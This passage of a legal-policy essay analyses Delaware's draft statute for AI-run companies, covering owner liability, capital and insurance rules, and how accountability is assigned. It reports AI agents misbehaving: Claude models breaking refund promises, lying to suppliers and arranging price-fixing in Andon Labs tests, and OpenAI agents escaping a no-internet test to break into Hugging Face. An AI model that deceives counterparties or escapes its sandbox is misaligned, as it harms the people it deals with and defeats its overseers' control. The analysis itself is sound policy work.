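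The sandbox would make it harder to split a single business among several AICs. Each innovation needs its own application (§ 8005(f)), the Sandbox Committee could refuse an obvious attempt to do this, and every AIC must hold the minimum capital amount. But the draft doesn't limit how many AICs one owner may have. If Delaware later made AICs available to anyone who filed the forms, as it does with LLCs, the committee's check would disappear.

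The shield may also protect owners less than the drafters intend. Ann Lipton, a business law scholar, has questioned whether an AIC would provide the promised protection, Jenkins reported. The shield might not hold outside Delaware. Section 81-104(2) makes Delaware law govern a member's liability, and courts elsewhere routinely accept the equivalent rule for Delaware LLCs. The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars have begun to ask whether those courts would also accept the rule for an AIC when a local resident sues.

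Clause (c) seems the most vulnerable part. If an AIC's truck injured someone in Ohio, an Ohio judge might accept that Delaware decides when a company's owner is liable for the company's debts. The judge might be less willing to let Delaware decide whether the victim can rely on Ohio's agency law, because agency law is not company law.

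## Whether an injured person would be paid

The second step in Comer's argument is that people harmed by an AIC's agent would go unpaid. Most AICs could probably pay for a dented car from their own money or insurance. The difficulty arises when the harm costs more than the company owns.

### Why a company with little to lose takes too little care

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this affects safety as well as compensation. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. He may therefore take up activities that do more harm than good and spend too little on precautions.

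In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets, y, are less than L will instead minimize x + p(x)y. Each extra dollar of care saves him less than it saves society, so he takes too little care, or none if his assets are small enough.

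Limited liability can make a harmful risk profitable, as in the invented example of the $40,000 shortcut, and it can also make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose an AIC has $1 million and a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. For $50,000 a year, it could buy a monitoring system that cuts the chance to 2%. The system would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm a year, twice its price. But the AIC can lose only its $1 million, so the system would save it an average of just $10,000 a year, and the owner has no financial reason to buy it.

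The AIC's incentive to buy the monitor also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In this example, the AIC would need $5 million at stake before the monitor was worth buying. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. If courts treated the monitor as proper care, buying it would remove the AIC's whole 3% risk of losing its assets, so about $1.7 million at stake would be enough. Shavell found that, in general, the problem is milder under negligence but doesn't disappear.

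Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong signs of the effect. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and attributed this to a wish to avoid liability. They didn't report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, so their finding doesn't show how often parent companies were isolating their risks.

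The effect also weakens one argument for AI-run companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect such companies to own the resources they need and to "respond rationally to legal incentives, like liability". But a company that responds rationally will ignore any part of a liability it could never pay.

### Customers can protect themselves, but bystanders can't

A supplier who sells to an AIC on credit can ask to see its accounts. If the company looks weak, the supplier can charge more, demand a guarantee from the owner or refuse the deal. A cyclist hit by the AIC's delivery robot has none of these options.

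Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, used this difference to argue for ending limited liability for torts while keeping it for contracts, where both sides can agree who bears the risk. Torts are wrongs, such as careless injuries, for which the law awards damages without any contract. In a tort case, they argued, limited liability lets the owner decide alone how much property victims can reach. They would separate voluntary from involuntary creditors by asking whether the victim could have judged the risk beforehand and declined to deal. A business customer hurt by a danger it could not have known about could therefore count as an involuntary creditor too.

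By that standard, the Delaware House of Representatives draft gives most of its protection to counterparties, who need it least. The Sandbox Committee must check that an applicant's plan protects counterparties if the test fails (§ 8006(e)), and a participant whose innovation fails must report what it did to keep them from harm (§ 8010(b)). Neither clause mentions bystanders, although applicants must describe the risks to them. Counterparties must also receive certain disclosures before they deal with an AIC (§ 8008). These don't include how much money the AIC has, but a counterparty can ask for that information.

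The main replies to Hansmann and Kraakman were practical. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in risky companies would end up with investors whom courts couldn't reach, such as investors abroad. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that rules on jurisdiction would stop any one state from making scattered shareholders pay. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* (1992), Hansmann and Kraakman answered that federal law could simplify collection, and that companies in risky industries could be required to keep, say, 60% of their shareholders within reach of American courts. They also pointed out that neither critic had offered a positive case for limited liability in tort, though they accepted that the merits depend on facts that are hard to establish.

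Most of these practical objections are much weaker for an AIC because it has a single owner, so a victim would need to pursue only one defendant rather than thousands. In the sandbox, that owner would be a Delaware entity, and it would consent to suits in Delaware courts by becoming a member (§ 81-904).

That defendant might still have no money. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that unlimited liability only moves the limit back to the point where the owner goes bankrupt. Someone could also form an LLC solely to own an AIC. To guard against this, the draft makes applicants prove at the start that they are adequately capitalized themselves (§ 8005(c)(9)), but it has no clear rule that they must stay that way. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, proposes a federal law that would address owners without assets by making the people who ultimately own and control a business liable for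 its torts.

### How much money an AIC must hold

Under § 81-102(1), an AIC is adequately capitalized on a given date if it:

- can continue as a going concern, that is, stay in business
- has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in
- can pay its debts as they fall due
- has total assets greater than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus the minimum capital amount
- has cash and cash equivalents at least equal to the minimum capital amount

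Money in an account the AIC has pledged to a lender doesn't count as cash. Cash equivalents are securities the AIC can sell quickly at a known price.

This is better for bystanders than the ordinary rule. Delaware sets no minimum capital for a corporation, as Shavell noted in 1986, and an LLC can start with almost nothing. Someone hit by a delivery van could easily find that the LLC operating it owned little else. This counts against Comer if he is claiming that AICs would leave victims worse off than ordinary companies do.

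How much better depends on the minimum capital amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State to set. It provides no figure or formula and doesn't instruct her to consider how much harm an AIC could do. She could choose $10,000 or $10 million. Under section 81-704(c), an AIC "may" buy insurance, but the draft doesn't require it.

Hansmann and Kraakman gave a reason to worry about leaving such a choice to Delaware. A state that earns fees from companies gains by protecting their owners, while many of the people those companies injure live elsewhere. If Delaware alone could decide, they suggested, it would have a strong incentive to cap a corporation's liability for any tort at, say, $5,000. The Secretary of State's department collects company fees, so it has some reason to keep the minimum low, but it also has a reason to keep it high, because a badly injured person with nothing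 to collect would weaken the case for making the AIC permanent.

### A hypothetical $10 million accident

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $0.5 million. An AIC has assets of $1 million, including $0.6 million in cash, and owes its suppliers $0.3 million. It meets the three parts of the test that don't depend on a fixed sum. Then its AI agent causes $10 million of harm to a bystander.

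| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Owed to suppliers | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Owed to the bystander | $0 | $10.0 million |
| Assets must exceed | $0.8 million | $10.8 million |
| Adequately capitalized? | Yes | No |

If all the creditors rank equally, they share $1 million against claims of $10.3 million, so each gets about 9.7 cents for each dollar owed. The bystander gets about $0.97 million and loses the other $9.03 million. The suppliers get $29,000.

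The real payment could well be lower, because these figures assume that the AIC's assets sell for their full value, that lawyers cost nothing, and that no lender has security. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that under bankruptcy law, creditors with security over a company's property collect before people it has injured. If the $0.3 million were a secured bank loan, the bystander would get $0.7 million.

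This AIC could pay in full for any harm up to $0.7 million, so Comer's second step holds only for accidents that cause more harm than that. A higher minimum would raise that limit.

The bystander's lawyer could argue that the AIC never passed the test, because $1 million wasn't "sufficient capital" for a business that might do $10 million of harm. If that argument succeeded, the owner would lose the extra protection against agency claims.

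The lawyer could also rely on the word "contingent". A contingent liability depends on an uncertain event, such as losing a pending lawsuit. Accountants don't normally record a liability for an accident that hasn't happened. But if a court counted a 3% chance of a $10 million accident at its expected cost, that would add $0.3 million to the AIC's liabilities. The AIC would then have needed more than $1.1 million and would have failed. The draft leaves open whether such a risk counts. That is a problem for owners as well as victims, because an owner can't be sure of passing until a judge has decided.

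### Whether the owner must make up the difference

Two parts of the draft seem to give opposite answers about the missing $9 million.

Under § 81-402(b), the member must "make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". If the member doesn't, it owes the money to the AIC, and a creditor may enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf (§ 81-403). After the accident, the AIC has $1 million and needs more than $10.8 million. Read literally, the draft would require the member to contribute about $9.8 million, enough to pay the bystander and the suppliers in full and leave the AIC with its $0.5 million minimum.

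But the basic shield in § 81-303(a) also covers liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". Making the owner contribute $9.8 million so that the AIC can pay a $10 million claim looks very much like what this clause forbids.

A victim's lawyer would have good arguments for the literal reading. The duty has no upper limit. The member owes it to the AIC under a separate section, so the lawyer could argue that it isn't a debt of the AIC. Creditors' right to enforce it would also be of little use if it ended when the company couldn't pay, since that is when they need it. The draft gives this right to every creditor, which should include an injured bystander with a court judgment, while the comparable right in Delaware's LLC Act is for creditors who relied on an owner's promise to contribute.

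The owner's lawyer would reply that the literal reading defeats limited liability, because an owner who had to cover every large loss would be protected only from losses that the AIC could pay anyway. That reading would also make the draft's special exceptions for fraud and for business outside the statement of purpose almost unnecessary. The phrase "by way of contribution" comes from the uniform LLC act, which also requires owners to pay their contributions but lets them choose how much to promise. The lawyer could also cite the bill's principal drafter, who told Spotlight Delaware that the bill is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does.

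A compromise reading would require the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalized only while it stays in business. The test's reference to a going concern supports this reading, because a company that is closing can't meet the test. After a disaster, the member could either put in the money or dissolve the AIC, which it may do at any time (§ 81-601). But § 81-402 doesn't limit the duty in this way, and a creditor could argue that the duty arose as soon as the accident happened.

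No court has considered this text, so all of these readings are untested. A judge would probably look for one that gives the shield some effect, so an injured person can't count on the $9.8 million. But the literal reading is plausible enough to support a lawsuit, and the threat of one might produce a better settlement.

Published commentary on the draft doesn't seem to address the conflict. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the member is "responsible for keeping the AIC adequately capitalized", without mentioning a limit. The Innovation Attorney says a lack of capital can expose the member to personal liability, but doesn't discuss how much the member would have to add.

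Which reading is correct matters a great deal for Comer's objection. On the literal reading, an owner with enough money would have to pay for the accident, and an AIC would expose owners to far more liability than an LLC. On the owner's reading, the bystander would be left with $0.97 million. The General Assembly could settle the question with one sentence stating the most a member can be required to contribute.

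### What could shrink or delay the payment

The owner may have taken the AIC's profits before the accident. Under § 81-407, the AIC can't pay its owner if the payment would leave it inadequately capitalized. The company in the example could pay out $0.1 million of its cash before reaching the minimum. The rule doesn't restrict payments of money above that minimum, so if the AIC had earned $5 million over the previous year, the owner could have taken all of it and left the same $0.9 million for victims. An owner who takes too much has to return the excess only if it knew that the payment broke the rule (§ 81-408).

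The AIC's duty to reimburse its member could also reduce what the bystander receives. Suppose the bystander sues the member as well, and the AIC advances $0.2 million for the member's lawyers before the case ends. That leaves $0.8 million to share, and the bystander's part falls to about $0.78 million. If the member instead paid its own lawyers and claimed the $0.2 million alongside the other creditors, the bystander would lose only about $20,000. An advance made after the accident might break the rule on payments to the owner, since the draft defines a distribution as any transfer of property to the member. If the AIC paid the lawyers directly, the payment might fall outside that definition.

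The reimbursement clause could also undermine the contribution duty, because its exceptions don't mention unpaid contributions. A member whom a creditor had forced to put in $9.8 million could ask the AIC to give it back. A court would surely try to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the failure to contribute as a breach of the duty of care, which is one of the exceptions. The drafters could avoid the problem by adding the contribution duty to the exceptions.

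Time limits matter more for an AIC than for most companies, because each test lasts at most 24 months and many AICs would probably close soon afterwards. While closing, an AIC can write to people it knows have claims and give them at least 120 days to respond. If it rejects a claim, the claimant has 90 days to sue (§ 81-603). For others, including people whose injuries haven't appeared yet, the AIC can publish a notice once in a newspaper circulating in Delaware, which someone in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to see. These claimants then have three years to sue (§ 81-604).

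A three-year period is not unusual. Hansmann and Kraakman noted that Delaware already used one for dissolved corporations, and that firms often close before slow-acting hazards are discovered. Under the draft, a claimant who sues in time can still recover what the AIC paid its owner after dissolution, but no more. The claimant may have trouble proving the case, though, because a participant must keep its records for only two years after leaving the sandbox (§ 8010(a)). It could lawfully delete the AI agent's log while there was still time to sue.

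Where a person can sue an AIC depends on whether they did business with it. A counterparty that did so after receiving the required disclosures must bring any dispute over the transaction in Delaware's Court of Chancery (§ 8008). A company arguing over a contract may not mind, because the court's judges know business disputes well, but distance could discourage a small firm in another state from pursuing a modest claim.

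The rule shouldn't normally apply to bystanders, because they haven't agreed to anything. However, § 8008(c)(3) also gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "in connection with a transaction", whether or not the person suing received the disclosures. If a robot hit a cyclist while delivering a customer's order, the AIC might argue that the injury was connected with that order. The argument is weak, and a Delaware statute can't by itself stop an Ohio court from hearing an Ohio accident case. Limiting the clause to the parties to the transaction would remove the doubt.

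### Insurance and larger capital requirements

The simplest response is to require more capital. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that a fixed amount would work, because no single figure suits every industry and regulators rarely know enough to set a different one for each. They gave the example of New York taxi companies, which in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) and similar cases carried only the minimum insurance that state law required. That insurance covered a small fraction of what a serious crash costs, and courts refused to make the owners pay the rest.

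Capital rules can also keep out businesses that are worth having. Shavell described a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but accidents were so unlikely that its average losses would be only about $100,000. He argued that a firm that could pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but that a $2 million asset requirement might exclude it. Such a requirement might exclude a small AIC in the same way.

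Compulsory insurance can ease that problem. If the AIC in the example had to carry $10 million of cover, the bystander could collect in full and the company would pay only a yearly premium. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a 3% chance of a $10 million loss would cost $300,000 a year to insure. An AIC that couldn't afford the premium would not be earning enough to cover its own risks.

Whether insurance would also make AICs safer depends on whether the insurer can check that the monitoring system is running. If it can, the premium should fall by $100,000, and the AIC will spend $50,000 on the monitor to get the discount. If it can't, the premium stays the same with or without the monitor, and the AIC has even less reason to buy it than it would without insurance, because its own money is no longer at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*,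 reached the same conclusion about insurance requirements generally.

An AIC might be easier to observe than many businesses because its AI agent must record every action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to price insurance from such evidence by linking an agent's observed behaviour and its setting to the losses an insurer would have to cover. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring a system's autonomy and charging higher premiums for highly autonomous systems in sensitive fields, unless they have safety mechanisms. Regulators would set a minimum level of cover. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone could encourage carelessness unless liability also depends on steps such as checking that an agent stayed within its limits.

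Insurers have only begun to sell AI-specific policies, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that most of the risk from AI agents sits in older policies that don't mention it or price it in. It reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. According to the paper, explicit cover worth billions of dollars should be achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate to make agents more insurable. Companies in a Delaware test that began in 2027 might therefore struggle to find large policies at sensible prices, especially if their businesses were unusual.

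Leaving insurance to each AIC's choice would be a poor solution. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* concludes that judgment-proof firms need an insurance mandate for this reason. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) is more hopeful about voluntary schemes. He proposes a register of AI agents that offers legal protection in return for registration. At its highest level, an agent's backers would post a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a set amount if they don't.

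Delaware could combine the two approaches, because forming an AIC is voluntary and the state can set conditions for doing so. The draft already lets the Sandbox Committee attach conditions to an approval (§ 8006(d)(5)), which could include insurance or a bond matched to the particular business. A firm that ran delivery robots would need much more cover than one that tested bookkeeping software, which might need little. The definition of the minimum capital amount does not clearly prevent the Secretary of State from varying that amount by business too. These measures are optional, though, and a committee keen to attract applicants could decline to impose them.

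The history of hazardous waste disposal in the United States suggests that financial requirements work best alongside liability for owners. Hansmann and Kraakman recount that in the 1970s the industry had many small firms with hardly any capital. Congress required minimum assets or insurance in 1976, and a 1980 law let courts hold parent companies and others connected with a site liable. The industry then shifted towards fewer, larger and better-funded firms. The AIC draft includes a similar financial requirement but, unlike the 1980 law, it limits liability by adding extra protection against agency claims.

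Some accidents would still cost more than any policy or bond would cover. States such as New Jersey and New York have set up public funds to compensate people injured by drivers who can't pay. Delaware could charge AICs to finance a similar fund, but it would need to amend the draft, which limits the application fee to roughly the cost of running the sandbox (§ 8005(d)).

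## Whether an owner could hide behind the AI's decisions

Comer concludes that owners could profit from reckless AI without being held responsible for it. Other critics share this concern, and TechSpot reports that they doubt the liability shield's exceptions do enough "when software makes the decisions and humans collect the profits".

After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong advice about a discount, the airline in effect told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as D'Souza (2026) recounts in *Principals*. The tribunal made the airline pay. But an airline that sold tickets to travel agencies through an AIC would have a stronger argument, because the AIC would actually be a separate legal entity.

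### Why fault is hard to place

Many legal claims don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Negligence, for example, depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. But a fraud victim must usually show that the defendant knew a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. Most serious crimes also require knowledge or intent.

Companies don't have minds, so courts treat what employees know and intend in their work as the company's own knowledge and intent. If a sales manager lies about a product, the company has lied. But if an AI agent writes the same false statement and no human knows about it, a court may find no state of mind to attribute to the company.

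One solution is to ask what the programmer knew, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it works badly for AI agents because the programmer may have had no idea what an agent would plan. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes these agents as able to make plans for a particular context in unpredictable environments.

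In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that "would be illegal if performed by humans". They propose designing agents to refuse illegal orders. The Delaware draft does not require this design, though it does require the AI agent to manage the company in compliance with the AIC chapter. The draft mainly addresses the problem by supplying the state of mind that would otherwise be missing.

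### What the draft presumes about the AI agent

Section 81-103(e) of the Delaware House of Representatives draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact the agent has or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Section 81-103(f) presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

Suppose an AIC supplies cleaning products to hotels, and its AI agent advises a hotel to store two chemicals together. The chemicals react and the gas injures a porter. The AIC would be presumed to know about the danger because the agent could have worked out the reaction from its training, even though it never considered it. Whether the agent is presumed to have intended the injury is judged by the standard of an ordinary person, who might not know that these chemicals react.

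The first presumption is very broad because a modern AI model can work out many more facts than any human manager knows. An injured person could therefore find it easier to prove knowledge against an AIC than against an ordinary company, which counts against Comer's liability objection.

Some of the wording needs clarifying. Subsection (e) uses "presumed", which normally lets a defendant offer evidence to the contrary, but § 81-103(a)(2) says a person is "deemed" to know the same facts, which suggests the defendant can't. Subsection (f) mentions the AI agent but not the AIC. A court would probably attribute the agent's intent to the company anyway, since the agent is its manager, but adding two words to name the AIC would remove the doubt.

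The presumption of intent may also fail in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors could have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent, when the prosecution has to prove it. Subsection (f) uses almost the same wording. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are therefore right that the draft applies criminal law "in full", but prosecutors might still struggle to prove that an AIC committed a crime.

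Neither presumption applies to the member (the owner), who could be liable indirectly only through the exception for willful lawbreaking. The exception's broad test depends on what "the person committing the violation" knew or should have known (§ 81-102(29)). If that person can be the AI agent or the AIC, the agent's presumed knowledge could make the violation willful even though the owner knew nothing. The victim would still have to show that the owner "used" the AIC to commit the violation.

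### How AI agents behave when they run businesses

The best public evidence comes from Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop Andon Market. The shop is a single business with no comparison, so it can't show how often AI managers break the law. Andon Labs' simulations are more useful here because they can be repeated.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, averaged about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. But its results varied widely, and in one run it became confused, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

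Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that the model sold some goods at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

These models were mostly incompetent, but a stronger one raised concerns about misconduct. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a harder test lasting one simulated year, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes to maximize its final bank balance. The model turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, beating the previous best of about $5,500. It also promised a customer a refund and decided not to pay it, and gave suppliers false information to get better prices. In a version with competing agents, it organized price-fixing.

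The test has limits. Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, so it might have treated real customers differently, and developers have released newer models since. The instruction also invited ruthless behaviour. But some owners would give a similar instruction, and the results show that an AI agent pursuing a lawful goal can break the law without anyone telling it to.

### An owner who orders a fraud

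If a member tells its AI agent to bill hospitals for software that was never delivered, the AIC is liable for the fraud. The member is also liable, both under the draft's fraud exception and for its own conduct, which § 81-302(c) leaves subject to ordinary law.

During the test the member would be a company, so a human must have given the order on its behalf. That person would be liable too, because someone who personally takes part in a fraud can't escape liability by acting through a company. Adding more companies between the person and the AIC wouldn't change that.

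The order would probably leave evidence, because participants must keep records that include everything an AI agent receives as input (§ 8001(10)b). An owner could illegally delete those records, but a human accomplice could also destroy papers. If the victim can prove the order, the owner is almost certain to be liable.

### An owner who sets a profit goal and avoids looking

Suppose the member tells the agent to double profits within a year and never checks how it does so. The agent starts promising business customers refunds that it doesn't pay. The customers should win against the AIC, because the draft presumes that the AIC knew the promises were false and that the agent intended the result. Whether they could also recover from the member is the least certain question in these cases.

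The first argument against the member would be that it "used" the AIC for a willful violation. The member would reply that it uses a company to break the law only if that is its aim. The text gives this reply some support. The drafters made the member liable for conduct it "caused or allowed" when the business is outside the statement of purpose, but they did not use those words for lawbreaking.

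The customers could then try the exception for business outside the statement of purpose, which covers a member who merely should have known. They would argue that an AIC may have only a lawful purpose, so unlawful conduct must be outside it. Delaware judges have some sympathy for this kind of reasoning. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". But this reading would make the separate exception for willful lawbreaking almost pointless, and a court would more likely say that a vending business stays within its stated purpose even when it cheats its customers.

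Ordinary negligence law may be more promising, at least for physical injuries. Giving an AI agent an aggressive goal without sensible limits could be careless, and Andon Labs' published results make it harder for an owner to claim that nobody could have expected trouble. But courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a customer who lost a refund might not recover anything, even though a cyclist injured by a hurried delivery robot would.

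Deliberately avoiding the truth doesn't always work as a defence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An owner who receives ten complaints and stops reading its email might meet that test, but one who simply never opens the agent's records probably wouldn't. The victim's lawyer could still point out that checking would have been easy, because the agent must document every action and the owner may read any record (§ 81-705(a)).

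The draft seems to address neglect by making the member owe the AIC a duty of care (§ 81-405). But only the member may sue in the AIC's name (§ 81-702), so ordinarily the member would have to sue itself. If the AIC went bankrupt, a trustee could probably bring the claim, because federal bankruptcy law transfers a company's legal claims to the trustee. A court-appointed receiver might try to bring it in a Delaware winding-up, but § 81-702 would be an obstacle.

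The people running a corporate member have duties of their own. Under Delaware law, as Gadinis (2026) summarizes it, boards must maintain systems to monitor "mission-critical" risks, and directors who don't try to do so breach their duty of loyalty. In the leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an ice cream maker's board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. A corporation whose main business was an AIC would probably need a system for monitoring the AIC's AI agent. But directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, so the cheated customers couldn't enforce it. An owner who used an LLC instead could largely remove such duties in the LLC's agreement.

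The General Assembly could solve much of this problem by making the extra protection against agency claims depend on monitoring as well as capital. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a general approach of offering legal immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure. The draft already lets officials audit participants' records, but a member's protection doesn't depend on the results. Under a requirement to review the agent's conduct regularly and act on warnings, an owner who refused to look would have less protection than one who complied.

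### An agent that breaks the law in a way nobody foresaw

Suppose an AIC books freight for manufacturers. Its owner chose a well-tested agent, told it to obey the law and reviewed its work every week. The agent then breaks into a rival's scheduling system so that the AIC's customers get their goods loaded first. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access during a test got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar cites the incident in calling for hearings.

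The AIC would very probably be liable to the rival. The draft presumes that the AIC's agent intended the break-in, and disruption to the rival's business is an obvious consequence. A less obvious consequence, such as the failure of a hospital's computers that happened to share a server, might fall outside the presumption, in which case the hospital would have to prove its claim in the ordinary way.

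The owner would probably not be liable. It didn't use the AIC to break the law, had no reason to know about the break-in, and took reasonable care. The main uncertainty is whether the owner would have to put more money into the AIC to cover the claim. If not, the owner could lose its investment but keep the profits it had lawfully withdrawn.

This is the clearest case of an owner profiting from an AI agent without paying for all the harm it does, but it doesn't fit Comer's complaint very well, because the owner wasn't reckless. The remaining objection is to limited liability itself. One could reasonably argue that whoever profits from a risky technology should be strictly liable for its accidents, as the law requires for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

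As people learn what AI agents do, fewer harms will count as unforeseeable. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if the details were surprising. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that an AI agent "could hack into systems and access data that it wasn't meant to access". OpenAI's agents did so the next month. An owner who ignored that risk in 2027 would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

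### A developer that owns an AIC through a thinly funded LLC

An AI developer could own an AIC through an LLC that has very little money. During the test, the LLC would be the AIC's member, and the developer would own the LLC.

The LLC must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies (§ 8005(c)(9)). Suppose the developer gives the LLC $2 million. The LLC puts $1 million into the AIC and later returns $950,000 to the developer, leaving itself $50,000. The AIC then causes $5 million of harm. The victim first collects the AIC's $1 million, if the AIC still has it and there are no other creditors. Even if a court orders the LLC to contribute everything it has, the victim gets only another $50,000 and is still owed $3.95 million.

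The victim has to collect the rest from the developer, and one way is to pierce the LLC's veil. The return of $950,000 would help, but might not be enough by itself.

Agency law might work better for the victim. Clause (c) of § 81-303 blocks agency claims against "the member", which here is the LLC, so it doesn't clearly protect the developer. If the developer's own staff controlled the AI agent and gave it instructions, the victim could argue that the AIC was acting as the developer's agent, and sue the developer without going through the LLC. The developer would answer that the legislature can't have meant to protect a direct owner while exposing an indirect one. But as the clause is written, a developer that owns the AIC through an LLC could lose a defence it would have as a direct owner.

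The victim could also sue the developer for making a dangerous AI agent, whoever owns the AIC. This would often be the best claim. The LLC therefore gives the most protection to a backer who supplied money but had no part in building or directing the agent.

The Sandbox Committee could prevent the problem by approving the LLC only if it must keep its money or the developer must guarantee the LLC's obligations.

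### Who the powerful bad actors could be

Comer's warning about powerful bad actors could refer to an AIC's owner, the investors behind that owner, or the company that built the AI agent. The draft treats them differently because its liability shield names only the member. Investors in a corporation or LLC that owns an AIC would mostly rely on the limited liability they already have. A developer that sells or licenses an agent to someone else's AIC would get no protection from § 81-303.

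Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would allow a company with no shareholders, but the company would still need "a human on the hook for its debts", according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Delaware's AIC would always have an owner, but no human would necessarily have to pay its debts. On this point Comer has more reason to object to Delaware's plan, even though Argentina's sounds more radical.

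A developer that isn't the member would face the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. A negligence claim requires proof that the developer was careless, for example by releasing an agent after tests by the developer showed that the agent committed fraud. Product liability law covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, and in most states the injured person can sometimes win without proving carelessness. Delaware is an exception because its Supreme Court decided in *Cline v. Prowler Industries* (1980) that injury claims over the sale of goods must rest on negligence or breach of warranty. A person injured by an AIC in Delaware could therefore have a harder case against the developer than a person injured in a neighbouring state.

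Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after using Character Technologies' chatbots sued the company, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims about the app's design go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Florida's attorney general has since filed a product liability suit against OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation, according to The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*.

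The Hugging Face break-in may produce rulings that are more relevant to AI agents. Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued the company on November 16 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, other developers will find it harder to argue that an agent's misconduct was unforeseeable.

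Developers would have several defences against someone harmed by an AIC. Product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, and an AI agent that cheats suppliers causes mostly financial losses. A developer could also blame the member, who may change the agent's structure, abilities and training (§ 81-205(c)). It could even use the draft's presumption of intent in its own defence, since a deliberate wrong by someone else can sometimes break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. A court should reject that argument, because a careful developer is supposed to guard against an agent's harmful choices, but the bill could rule it out expressly.

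An AIC could also have its own claim against the developer, for instance if the agent didn't work as promised, and winning it would bring in money for the AIC's victims. But developers' contracts with business customers often limit such claims, and the member decides whether to sue. If the developer owns the member, as with the thinly funded LLC, it is unlikely to order a lawsuit against itself.

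Even a strong claim against a developer may go unpaid. Character Technologies is in bankruptcy, and Delaware and other states have filed a notice in the case seeking protections for children, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

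## Whether AI-run companies would be less accountable than they are now

Whether an AIC would make owners less accountable, as Comer's liability objection holds, depends on the alternative. An AIC leaves victims one fewer person to sue than a company with a human in charge, but it gives them a company to sue, which they would not have if the alternative were anonymous software trading over the internet. Supporters of the draft think anonymous software is the realistic comparison.

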